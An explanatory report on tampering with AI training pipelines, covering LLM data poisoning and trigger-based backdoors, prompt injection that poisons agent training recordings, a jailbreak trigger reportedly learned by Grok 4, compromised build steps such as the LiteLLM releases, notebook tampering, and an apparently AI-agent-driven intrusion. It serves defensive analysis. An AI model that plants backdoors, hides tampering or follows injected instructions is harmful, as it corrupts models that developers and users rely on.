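# Poisoned data, malicious notebooks and compromised build steps in AI training: what detection can and cannot catch

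## How a training pipeline works and where it can be tampered with

A large language model is a program whose behavior comes mostly from training rather than from rules that engineers write. Engineers collect text and run software that adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts that text well. Then they train it further on examples of good answers. The training pipeline is the data, code, machines and automated steps that produce the trained model. Someone who can change part of the pipeline may be able to change the model, and the change can be hard to see afterwards because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code.

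Security specialists treat tampering as a problem of integrity, which means keeping data and systems free from unauthorized changes. Banerjee, who writes for the compute policy team of the think tank IAPS, argues that integrity is in some ways harder to protect in AI than in ordinary software, because bad training examples can alter a model's outputs without leaving a clear trace in the finished weights.

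### From web crawl to checkpoint

Most leading developers publish little about their pipelines, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, has published nearly all of one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The institute released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) along with the finished models.

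The team's main raw material was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They began with 104 of its snapshots, which held 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, pages of the wrong length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages without English text, leaving 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated boilerplate left 9.7 billion. Small classifiers then sorted the pages by topic and scored their quality, and the team dropped low-scoring pages and repeated high-scoring ones. In one of the paper's examples, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times.

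These steps check whether a page is in English, original and reasonably well written, but none of them screens for tampering. A page written by an attacker can meet all three criteria, and if it scores well, it may be used in training several times.

The final mix held 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 3.87 billion documents. Common Crawl supplied 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6% and code from GitHub 6.9%. Mathematical web pages, preprints and encyclopedias made up the rest. Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, taught the model to predict the next token of this text. Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve the model's coding, mathematics and question answering, and one on long documents.

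Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and an automatic grader rewards good attempts. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for Olmo 3 at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining amount, so a planted example makes up a far larger share of the post-training data than it would of the crawl.

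Olmo 3 drew heavily on public collections. Developers can also buy data, pay people to write or rate answers, or record a stronger model at work. The people who can write to a pipeline are therefore a larger group than the staff who run it:

| Part of the pipeline | What goes in | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Web pages, public code, PDFs | Anyone who publishes online; compilers of datasets; staff who run the filters |
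| Post-training data | Example answers, ratings, recordings of other models | Data vendors, paid annotators, staff |
| Training code | Scripts, notebooks, software packages | Staff; authors of the packages; holders of stolen staff passwords |
| Build and publishing steps | Automation settings, outside tools | Staff with rights to the code repository; makers of the tools |
| Published checkpoint | The file of weights | Whoever holds the upload credentials |

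Banerjee mainly distinguishes between attacks from outside the company and attacks from inside it. Outsiders can reach pretraining data because it comes from the public web, but they cannot control whether their text survives filtering, and later training may undo its effect. Post-training data is mostly private, so tampering with it usually requires inside access.

Even without access to a training dataset, an attacker can poison it. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied the training of agents, models that act through tools such as a web browser. Developers often record a strong "teacher" model carrying out tasks on websites, then train a cheaper model on the recordings. Someone who controls only a web page can hide instructions in it, and if the teacher follows them, the recorded misstep becomes a training example.

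### Poisoning, backdoors and their look-alikes

Data poisoning means placing examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Some attackers only want to make the model worse. Others want a backdoor, which is behavior that the model shows only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a string of characters, a topic or a situation. Boisvert and colleagues describe a backdoored model as one that follows a malicious policy π† when an observation *o* contains the trigger *t*, and otherwise follows π*, the policy its developer intended. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. Ordinary testing shows only the intended behavior unless a tester happens to use the trigger.

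Prompt injection can cause the same misbehavior as poisoning without changing the model's weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference vocabulary from the US standards agency NIST, explains that language models receive instructions and data through one channel. A web page or a file can therefore carry text that the model follows as if its user had typed it. The behavior ends when the text is gone, whereas poisoning puts the behavior in the weights and so in every copy of the model. The web-page attack on teacher models uses prompt injection to carry out poisoning.

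Bad data can also enter a training set without an attacker. Banerjee gives the example of Grok 4, an xAI model trained on data from the social network X. A researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator had posted many jailbreaks on X, which are prompts that get models past their safety rules. According to Banerjee, the prompt "!Pliny" was then enough to remove Grok 4's safeguards. Banerjee knows of no evidence that anyone intended this. A scanner that found such a trigger could not tell whether someone had planted it deliberately.

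Writers use "model poisoning" to mean two different things. Vassilev and colleagues mean an attacker's interference with the model itself, including its weights. *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins's account of attacks that IBM's security testers carry out for clients, also applies the term to hiding ordinary malicious software in a model file so that it runs when somebody loads the file. Malware scanners are built to find hidden software, so they can't detect a backdoor in a model whose file contains only numbers.

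### Notebooks and runners

Much training code starts in a notebook, a document that mixes text, runnable code cells and saved outputs. Jupyter is the best-known program for making notebooks. A data scientist can load a dataset in one cell, draw a chart in the next, start a training run in another, and send the whole document to a colleague.

Opening a notebook and running it carry very different risks. The documentation of IPython, Jupyter's predecessor, states the principle that no code should execute just because a user has opened someone else's notebook. Saved outputs complicate this because they can contain JavaScript, which the browser displaying the notebook could run. Jupyter therefore blocks JavaScript in outputs that the current user did not generate. To recognize the user's own outputs, it computes a signature from the notebook's contents and a secret key whenever the user runs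 and saves the notebook.

These protections apply when a user opens a notebook. Once the user runs a cell, Jupyter treats the code as trusted, like any other program, and the code can do anything the user can, such as read files, contact other machines or start a training job. Hawkins adds that notebooks can contain credentials for outside services, so an attacker may want to steal a notebook as well as tamper with it.

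When code moves beyond the notebook, teams usually automate the routine work with CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery), a set of steps that test, build and publish software whenever code changes. After an engineer saves a change to the shared repository, a machine called a runner downloads the code, installs the packages it needs, runs the tests and, if they pass, uploads the resulting artifact. An artifact is any file that a pipeline produces or consumes, and in an AI company it may be a checkpoint. Hawkins reports that training environments commonly pull updated code from a repository and run it automatically, so anyone who can edit the repository can get commands to run on the training machines.

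Uploading requires credentials, which makes the runners that handle them valuable to attackers. GitHub, the largest host of shared code, says its automated workflows handle stored secrets, a token for the repository itself, and short-lived tokens for cloud services. A workflow's permissions depend on the event that starts it. According to GitHub's *Compromised runners*, a workflow started by a change proposed from an outsider's copy of a repository normally gets read-only access and no secrets. Other events can give an attacker on the runner a chance to steal secrets or write to the repository.

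A runner thus executes code from many authors on a machine that can publish in the company's name. In June 2026, according to the security vendor NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, attackers exploited this combination by hijacking CI/CD publishing credentials and pushing malicious versions of 32 packages to npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software.

### Three routes to the same flaw

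A company might fine-tune a coding assistant by downloading an open model, buying 50,000 worked programming examples from a vendor, training the model on them with scripts from its own repository, and publishing the result through CI/CD. An attacker might want the assistant to leave out a permission check whenever a project mentions a certain bank, but write sound code in all other projects.

The data route is the most direct. The attacker adds examples that pair the bank's name with code that lacks the check. These examples remain in the dataset, so someone who screens it has a chance of finding them.

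An attacker who tampers with the training code can leave the stored dataset clean. The modified script or notebook alters the examples as it loads them, or changes what the training rewards. A reviewer could read all 50,000 stored examples and find nothing wrong, because the evidence is in the code and in any difference between the stored data and the data that reached the model.

An attacker can exploit the pipeline's automation even when the data and training code are sound. A compromised publishing step can upload a different checkpoint from the one the company trained. Banerjee calls this a model swap and points out that it bypasses every data-level defense. The company could catch it by comparing the uploaded file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with a trusted record of the original's hash, provided the attacker could not also alter that record.

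In each case, customers would encounter the same missing check. Testing the finished assistant could in principle expose it whatever the route, but only if the tester thought to include the bank. According to Banerjee, the attacker faces a trade-off, because a trigger that fires in many projects will probably be found before release, while an obscure one affects only the few projects that contain it.

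Attackers differ in how many of these routes they can use. An outsider who can only publish text is mostly limited to tampering with data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers activists who want to spoil the material that chatbots learn from. A supplier has more options because the company brings the supplier's products into its pipeline. The supplier might sell the training examples, maintain a package that the training script imports, or publish the base model, which may already contain a backdoor when the company starts work. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post from Microsoft's security researchers, warns that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can turn coding agents against their users. Someone with inside access, whether an employee or an intruder with an employee's password, may be able to use every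 route and study the company's filters beforehand.

### Measuring detection and attack

Suppose the company screens 1,000 of the vendor's examples, of which 10 are poisoned. The screen flags 8 of the poisoned examples and 20 of the 990 clean ones. Its recall, the share of poisoned examples it catches, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of clean examples it wrongly flags, is about 2%. Even with these decent figures, a reviewer must read 28 flagged examples to find the 8 poisoned ones.

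In a corpus as large as Olmo 3's, a detector with a 2% false positive rate would flag about 77 million clean documents, while the number of poisoned documents could be very small. In *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, Anand (2026) cites a joint study by Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

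Attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the poisoned model does what the attacker intended. If the assistant gets 200 tasks that mention the bank and leaves out the check in 170, the rate is 85%. A careful tester also runs 200 tasks without the bank's name. If the check is missing from only 2 of those, a general tendency to omit it cannot explain the 85% rate. A screen with 80% recall may barely lower the attack success rate if the 20% of poisoned examples it misses are enough to teach the behavior.

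Researchers also measure how well the poisoned model performs its normal tasks. Boisvert and colleagues call an attack stealthy when the agent still completes most of its tasks and the attack success rate is high. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in small coding agents, compares scores on ordinary coding benchmarks before and after poisoning. A competent attacker tries to preserve those scores, so a good benchmark result is weak evidence that a model has not been poisoned.

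### What different kinds of evidence can show

An incident report shows that a compromise happened, but not how often compromises happen, because companies disclose some, keep others quiet and presumably never notice the rest. Vulnerability records show that particular versions of a program had a flaw, whether or not anyone exploited it. An experiment shows what is possible under conditions the experimenter chose, but not how common the attack is outside the laboratory. Measurements of the web can partly fill that gap by estimating how much text an outsider could get into a crawl, but they don't show whether anyone has poisoned a corpus this way.

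Tests of detectors measure recall and false positive rates on the attacks the testers tried. An attacker who has studied a detector may do better than those figures suggest. Mathematical proofs can cover attacks nobody has tried, as long as real training satisfies their assumptions.

Provenance checks trace where a file came from and what was done to it. Both these checks and reviews of training jobs depend on trustworthy records. NSFOCUS reports that the malicious npm packages in the June 2026 attack carried supply-chain integrity signatures because the attackers had hijacked the publishing system's credentials.

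## Incident reports: compromised build steps and packages

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets one program call models from many AI companies. Attackers published malicious versions of it in March and October 2026. The maintainers, the package index that distributed the library and an engineer whose laptop crashed all wrote detailed accounts of the March attack, so readers can trace the damage from one build step to companies that did not know about it.

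### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March attack began with Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that many projects run in CI/CD to check their software for known flaws. One of Trivy's GitHub workflows was a type that runs code from an outsider's proposed change with the repository's own privileges. An attacker used this workflow to break in, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim of TeamPCP's ongoing supply chain attack*.

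On March 19 a group called TeamPCP used one of Trivy's service accounts, which are for automated jobs, to publish a poisoned release. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) adds that the group tampered with 75 of the 76 version tags on the GitHub component that other projects use to run Trivy. A tag is a label that can be moved from one version of the code to another, so a project that requested the component by tag could get malicious code without changing anything itself. Identifying the component by cryptographic hash would have kept the project on the old code.

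LiteLLM's build ran Trivy unpinned, so it used whatever version was current. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, list two further weaknesses. All the build's steps shared one environment, and that environment held the long-lived credentials for publishing releases. Any step could therefore read the credentials, including the scanner, which did not need them. Dholakia and Jaff believe the malicious scanner picked them up during a routine scan.

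On March 24 the attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reported initial evidence that they uploaded the files directly, bypassing the project's release process. The maintainers found no malicious code in the main branch of the public repository. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the first public warning, noted that the repository had no release matching version 1.82.8.

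Comparing the LiteLLM package on PyPI with its public source that day would have exposed the attack. Reading every line of the source would not have, because the malicious code was only in the package. The maintainers later compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the source and found that all 20 matched.

### How long the malicious releases stayed up

Accounts of how long the exposure lasted range from about 40 minutes to about five and a half hours. Dholakia and Jaff wrote that PyPI quarantined the packages, which blocks further downloads, after about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes. NHS Digital (2026), which issues security alerts to England's health service, gave a quarantine time that implies an exposure of almost exactly three hours.

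A minute-by-minute log in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) helps to decide between them. All times are UTC on March 24.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10:39 | Version 1.82.7 appears on PyPI | Dholakia and Jaff |
| 10:52 | Version 1.82.8 appears on PyPI | FutureSearch |
| 10:58 | An engineer's laptop downloads 1.82.8 | FutureSearch |
| 11:09 | The engineer forces the frozen laptop to restart | FutureSearch |
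| 11:58 | A fresh download still contains the malware; the engineer emails PyPI | FutureSearch |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the package | Calculated from PyPI's intervals |
| By 16:00 | PyPI and the maintainers have deleted both versions | Dholakia and Jaff |

The best-supported estimate is that the malware was available for about two and a half hours. PyPI, which holds the server logs, says it received the first report 79 minutes after the first upload, and the engineer logged sending the email in that same minute. The malware was still available then, so the 40-minute figure can't be right. The five-and-a-half-hour figure comes from LiteLLM's advice to anyone who installed the package before 16:00, when the deletion was complete. That was a sensible margin for a warning, but downloads had stopped well before then.

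During the attack, users and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, by PyPI's count. By comparing that number with LiteLLM's normal traffic, PyPI estimated that 40–50% of installations were unpinned and fetched the newest version each time. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were not affected because that image pins its dependencies.

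The number of downloads isn't the number of victims, since one automated build may fetch the same package many times a day. The security firm CloudSEK estimated that the attack reached 2,500 organizations and more than 430,000 CI/CD pipelines, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). CloudSEK describes these figures as reconstructed exposure that needs independent verification. The pipeline figure is more than three times PyPI's download count, so it must include many pipelines that never fetched a malicious copy directly from PyPI.

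### A bug in the malware

Both versions contained a program that searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, access keys and similar secrets, encrypted what it found and sent it to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's. On a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines managed together), the program also tried to spread to every machine in the cluster. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, even if the user's program doesn't use LiteLLM.

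That startup file led to the attack's discovery. McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, was using the code editor Cursor when it launched a plugin that depended on LiteLLM and downloaded LiteLLM's newest version. The startup file launched another copy of Python, which ran the file again, and this repeated until about 11,000 processes had frozen the laptop. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* also treats the runaway copying as unintended. The forced restart interrupted the malware while it was installing itself permanently, leaving an empty file.

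McMahon then investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its initial diagnosis was that the suspicious commands came from a runaway loop in his own tools, not malware. He kept asking, and Claude Code found the malicious file 27 minutes into the session.

According to InfoQ (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy observed that the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without this mistake. The order of events supports him. Version 1.82.7 had the credential-stealing code but lacked the startup file, and it had been on PyPI 13 minutes longer. FutureSearch added it to the public warning only at 12:30, after the crash had made people look at the package. Someone using the repository owner's account then closed the public discussion of the attack on GitHub, and hundreds of bots flooded it with spam. FutureSearch took this to mean that the attackers very likely controlled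 the account.

### Mercor and its customers

Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. This kind of data goes into post-training.

At the beginning of April, Mercor confirmed a security breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. Its spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said the company had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside forensics experts were investigating. An extortion group called Lapsus$ said it had Mercor's data. Smalley reported in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that the group claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes, while Nolan reported a claim of as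 much as four terabytes. Mercor did not answer either reporter's questions about Lapsus$, and it remained unclear how the group obtained the data.

Mercor's customers responded in different ways. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), which drew on reporting by WIRED. Meta made no public statement, and Anthropic had not commented on its exposure by April 4. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated. An OpenAI spokesperson said the breach did not affect the company's user data, Benzinga reported, but OpenAI was still reviewing its proprietary datasets.

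The customers worried mainly about secrecy. The stolen files may have included AI companies' criteria for selecting data and their instructions to the people who label it. Competitors would want these documents, and so would an attacker trying to write poisoned examples that pass a customer's checks.

All of these reports concern copied data. In the statements that news outlets carried, neither Mercor nor its customers addressed whether an intruder had changed any training examples. Credentials that give read access to a database sometimes give write access too, so an intruder might have been able to change them. Investigators could check by comparing the datasets Mercor delivered after March 24 with earlier copies, provided somebody had kept those copies out of the intruder's reach.

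### The October release

After March, LiteLLM moved its release process to a new pipeline with isolated environments and stronger checks. It also replaced its permanent PyPI credentials with short-lived ones. In October, an attacker bypassed all of these measures with a key the company had forgotten to revoke.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the intrusion to May 27, when a configuration file in a public LiteLLM repository exposed the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On October 10 the attacker used the key to enter the tool, which held a GitHub login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization. The tool needed a token to propose code changes, but not one with the owner's permissions.

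The attacker then ran automated workflows in LiteLLM's internal repositories to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. The attacker, who now controlled several identities, tried to redirect the release pipeline to a malicious repository but could not get the change approved. The attacker got around this with the owner's token, which could be used to turn off the approval rules.

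A release normally also needs approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any engineer could approve a release that another engineer had started. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it.

In March the attackers had bypassed the build. This time, as LiteLLM acknowledged, the company's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0, so a signature check would not have caught it. The malicious npm packages of June 2026 had also been signed. The release appeared at about 11:40 UTC on October 21. The company froze it on PyPI by 13:23 and removed the Docker images by 14:20.

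The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The malware again stole credentials. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they could run. Criminals use such accounts to run AI services at the victim's expense. As of October 26, no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack, but LiteLLM has not named the October attacker.

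### Ultralytics and PyTorch

Ultralytics publishes YOLO, a popular family of models that find objects in images. In December 2024 attackers proposed a change to its code from a branch (a separate line of edits) whose name contained commands. An automated workflow inserted the name into a command line and ran it. The attackers used this access to add a cryptocurrency miner to two releases on PyPI, and a few days later they used a stolen publishing token to release two more compromised versions. PyPI now warns projects about workflows that attackers can exploit in this way.

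Users caught the Ultralytics attack because the miner used a lot of processing power and because the published package contained code that wasn't in the repository. The same access would have let the attackers run any code on machines where people train vision models, including code that altered the training.

In January 2024, two security researchers, Adnan Khan and John Stawinski, published an account of how they gained access to the build machines of PyTorch, the software library developers use to train most large models. They first had a trivial correction accepted, because the project's settings allowed past contributors' proposed changes to run on those machines without approval. The project did not wipe the machines between jobs, so the pair could stay on one and collect credentials from later jobs.

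With those credentials they could have replaced PyTorch's published releases. They left the releases unchanged and reported the weakness in August 2023 to Meta, where PyTorch originated. The public learned of this route into PyTorch because the people who found it disclosed it. An attacker who wanted to change how models train would have had good reason to keep it secret.

### Whether a build compromise has changed a model

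The payloads in these incidents stole credentials or mined cryptocurrency. None of the accounts of LiteLLM, Mercor or Ultralytics describes a model that behaved differently afterwards. These few incidents don't rule out that a build compromise has altered a model elsewhere.

Such attacks may well be rare. Attackers can profit from stolen credentials immediately, but they benefit from a backdoored model only if the victim finishes training it, releases it and uses it in a way they can exploit. To plant the backdoor, they also need to know a lot about how the victim trains models. LiteLLM connects applications to finished models, so many of the machines that installed it were presumably not training anything.

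The October intruder's behavior is more direct evidence. This person or group had owner-level access to LiteLLM's repositories for 11 days. Jensen and Wang found that the intruder searched the company's other internal systems mainly for tokens that give access to paid AI services. That fits a thief who wants something to sell or use immediately, but it is little evidence of how a more patient government or competitor would behave.

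The other possibility is that such attacks happen and nobody notices. McMahon's laptop froze, the Ultralytics miner slowed users' machines, and a stolen cloud account eventually leads to a bill. A modified training script could plant a backdoor without causing a crash or a bill that would prompt an investigation.

Victims may not have looked for changed models, either. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to replace their credentials, search for leftover files and check which versions they had installed. It did not suggest checking models or training data. That was reasonable given what the malware did, but those checks would not have revealed someone using a stolen credential weeks later to edit a dataset.

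The absence of public reports is stronger evidence that these attacks don't happen if victims would be likely to notice and disclose them. Suppose ten companies had each suffered a build compromise that changed a model, and each had a 5% chance of detecting it and making it public. The probability of no public cases would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each company had a 50% chance, the probability would be about 0.1%. Nobody has measured the real figure, but even the noisy attacks of 2026 came to light partly by luck, so 5% seems closer than 50% for a quiet attack. If so, the absence of reports is weak evidence that quiet attacks don't happen.

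The same difficulty limits the "dependency cooldown" that PyPI recommends, a setting that makes an installer ignore any release younger than, for example, three days. A three-day cooldown would have worked well against both LiteLLM attacks, because the malicious versions were gone from PyPI within hours. But a cooldown works only if somebody else installs the package and notices the problem before the wait is over. A release that quietly changed how models train could easily go undetected for longer than three days.

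## Notebooks: vulnerability records and security exercises

Compromised packages, such as the malicious LiteLLM releases, can enter a training environment through a notebook, because notebooks often begin with a cell that installs the software the other cells need. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (Jiang, Pressato and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a Google DeepMind example whose first cell installs several packages, with a comment that people working on their own machines can skip it. Python's installer doesn't require a version number, so these installs can be unpinned, as many LiteLLM installs were.

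### Where unwanted code can sit

Jupyter stores a notebook as a text file in JSON, a common format for structured data. According to Jupyter's format documentation, the file holds metadata, text, code and saved output. Each code cell has its source, its outputs and an execution count, which records its place in the order of runs. When a user runs a cell, Jupyter sends the source to a separate process called a kernel, which executes it, returns the output and keeps the resulting variables and functions in memory.

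Unwanted code can sit in several places in or around the file:

| Place | When the code can run | What a reader of the notebook sees |
|---|---|---|
| Code cell | When a user runs the cell | The source code |
| Install command | When a user runs the cell and the installer fetches a package | The package's name, but not its contents |
| Saved output | When a browser displays it, if Jupyter trusts the notebook | A chart or table, but not the script behind it |
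| Metadata | Never by itself, though other programs may read and act on it | Usually nothing |
| File beside the notebook | When a cell imports it or another tool picks it up | Nothing, unless the reader checks the folder |
| Startup script on the notebook's machine | When the machine starts | Nothing |

Even changes to visible cells can be hard to review. Ordinary comparison tools work line by line, so a regenerated image can appear as thousands of changed lines. Jiang and colleagues describe a bug fix that swapped two arguments in one line of code. The comparison also showed a new input file, a large block of changed numbers in a saved output, and new execution counts. The same clutter would hide sabotage equally well. If a line like that measures a model's error, the order of the arguments can determine whether training rewards right or wrong answers.

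The researchers looked for real changes by extracting the code cells and comparing their syntax trees, which represent the structure of code without its outputs or layout. A team reviewing notebooks could do the same.

Bad code can also spread by copying. Earlier research cited by Jiang and colleagues found that, across 2.7 million GitHub notebooks, 70% of code snippets were copies and half of the notebooks contained no unique snippet.

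### What the saved file leaves out

Users can run notebook cells in any order, run one twice, or delete one after running it, and the kernel keeps the effects in memory. In one project that Jiang and colleagues examined, a developer renamed a function but missed some of the places that used the old name. The notebook kept working because the old function was still in memory, but it would have failed for anyone who ran it in a new kernel.

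The same behavior can conceal tampering. For example, someone could run a cell that changes the labels on 300 of 50,000 training examples, delete that cell, run the training cell and save the notebook. The saved file would contain only sound code, but the model would have been trained on altered labels that this code does not produce.

If a notebook's execution counts jump from 4 to 6, run 5 is missing, but this may only mean that the user ran a cell twice. Investigators can restart the kernel and run every cell from top to bottom to see what the saved code does, but to learn what happened in the earlier session, they need a log that the user could not edit.

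### What Jupyter's trust signature means

When a user runs and saves a notebook, Jupyter stores the notebook's signature in a database that only that user can write to. When the user opens a notebook, Jupyter computes its signature and checks the database for a match. If it finds one, it loads HTML and JavaScript in the saved outputs as active content. Otherwise, it blocks the JavaScript and sanitizes the HTML. Jupyter never treats HTML or JavaScript in text cells as trusted, whoever wrote it.

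During a session, Jupyter tracks trust for each output, but it treats a newly opened file as either wholly trusted or wholly untrusted. If a user saves a notebook with even one untrusted output, Jupyter stores no signature. The user can clear that output, rerun the cell or declare the whole notebook trusted. Declaring it trusted adds a signature to the database without inspecting the code.

Jupyter's developers base trust on the question "Did the current user do this?", which doesn't establish whether the cells are safe to run. A malicious notebook becomes trusted once its victim has run and saved it. Because each user has a different key, a colleague's notebook opens as untrusted even if it is harmless. Rerunning its cells would make it trusted, but that means executing the code before anyone has established that it is safe. Teams can also share a signature database, so that outputs from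 one member's run are trusted when other members open the notebook.

Even the protection against scripts running when a notebook is opened has sometimes failed. Jiang and colleagues point to CVE-2024-43805, a publicly recorded vulnerability in JupyterLab, Jupyter's newer interface. Opening a specially crafted notebook could let an attacker run a script in the victim's browser.

### Flaws in the software around notebooks

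Jiang and colleagues studied the kinds of security problems Jupyter's developers deal with by collecting 40,962 commits (saved code changes) from 156 repositories of Jupyter infrastructure. A keyword search of the commit messages left 400 candidates, and a language model matched 323 of these to a standard list of software weaknesses. Most of the 323 were irrelevant notices from automated scans in a single repository. After removing those and checking the rest by hand, the researchers had 62 security-related commits.

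The largest group, 19 commits, concerned failures of protective mechanisms. Fourteen of these dealt with cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a logged-in user's browser send commands to another service. Another 17 commits concerned access control. These problems are common in web software, and Jupyter has them because it runs as a web server.

Most of the 62 commits fixed flaws, but some relaxed security settings to make Jupyter easier to install for a single user. The search would also have missed any fix whose message didn't mention security. The commits are therefore a sample of the developers' security work and can't be used to count Jupyter's flaws.

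The researchers reported no security issues in notebook documents themselves, but this is weak evidence that malicious notebooks are rare. They read only 230 bugs by hand, and their GitHub notebooks came from popular, active projects. They were also classifying programming mistakes, not looking for code that someone had hidden.

A flaw recorded in December 2025 in nbconvert, Jupyter's tool for exporting notebooks to other formats, shows how a clean notebook can still lead to an attack. *Code Execution in Jupyter Notebook Exports*, a report by the security company Imperva republished by Security Boulevard, describes how the flaw affected PDF exports on Windows. If the notebook contained a certain type of image, nbconvert searched for a separate drawing program to convert it. Windows includes the current folder in such a search by default, so an attacker could put a script with the drawing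 program's name beside the notebook, and the export would run it with the user's privileges.

Reading every cell would not have revealed the flaw, CVE-2025-53000. Imperva reported it on June 8, and Jupyter's team reproduced it four days later but eventually stopped replying. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53000* (2025) dates the public record to December 17. No fix existed when Imperva published its findings, but Debian's *CVE-2025-53000* lists the flaw as patched in version 7.17.0.

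### Marimo: from advisory to intrusion in ten hours

Marimo is a newer alternative to Jupyter that stores notebooks as ordinary Python files. On April 8, 2026, its developers disclosed that the built-in terminal accepted connections without a login. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-39987* (2026), marimo's other connection points checked who the user was, but the terminal checked only the program's running mode and the platform. Anyone who could reach a vulnerable server over the network could run commands on it.

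The security company Sysdig set up decoy marimo servers within hours of the advisory. Its *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) reports that the first attack came 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory. Sysdig knew of no public attack code at the time, so the attacker had apparently worked from the advisory's description. In a later session, the attacker stole fake cloud credentials from a settings file in under three minutes. Another 125 IP addresses probed the decoys without exploiting the flaw.

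Defenders had conflicting information about which versions to replace. Sysdig named 0.20.4 as the last vulnerable version, but marimo's *Security Release CWE 306 Remote Code Execution via Terminal WebSocket Authentication Bypass* gives 0.22.5. GCVE's *CVE-2026-39987* (2026) agrees with marimo, listing all versions before 0.23.0 as vulnerable. A team that relied on Sysdig's number could have left a vulnerable server running.

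Attacks continued after the first night. *CVE-2026-39987 update* (Clark, 2026) reports 662 exploitation events on Sysdig's decoys between April 11 and 14. Some intruders used planted passwords to log in to decoy databases, and one tried to install a remote-control program.

On May 10, Sysdig recorded an intrusion that a language-model agent appeared to drive. The agent found two cloud credentials on a marimo server and used them to obtain a key to another machine, from which it copied an internal database in less than two minutes. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, puts the whole attack at under an hour, but the post's timeline spans about 69 minutes.

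None of these accounts describes anyone changing a dataset or a training script, but decoys are poorly suited to detecting that. They presumably had no real training runs, so an attacker who wanted to alter a model would have found nothing worth changing. The event counts measure attackers' interest in marimo, not how many real companies they broke into.

### IBM's route from a notebook to stored models

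Hawkins's team at IBM has attacked training systems at clients' request, and one of its methods uses a notebook. Hawkins describes an attacker who starts with a phishing message, gains higher privileges on the company network and reaches a data scientist's workstation. The attacker uses credentials found there to access Azure ML, Microsoft's service for training models. A notebook on the service contains a readable password for MLflow, a program that tracks training runs and keeps a registry of models. The attacker logs in to MLflow, lists the registered models and downloads one.

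The defender has several chances to notice the attack. The phishing and the movement between machines can trigger ordinary security alerts, so Hawkins recommends extra monitoring of data scientists' workstations. A scan for exposed secrets could have found the MLflow password before the attacker did. MLflow's access log can show someone listing and downloading models, but Hawkins notes that administrators must add logging options when they start the server. Without those options, the company might have no useful record of the theft.

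That route ends with a stolen model, but in a separate exercise on SageMaker, Amazon's training service, the testers replaced a model. They began with stolen cloud credentials that let them write to file storage but only read from SageMaker. This was enough to replace the model because a registered model's files sit in ordinary storage. A company that restricts who can edit its model registry can therefore still lose control of its models if too many accounts can write to the storage behind it. The testers' replacement file ran commands when loaded, a danger the next section covers, but the same access would also have let them substitute different weights.

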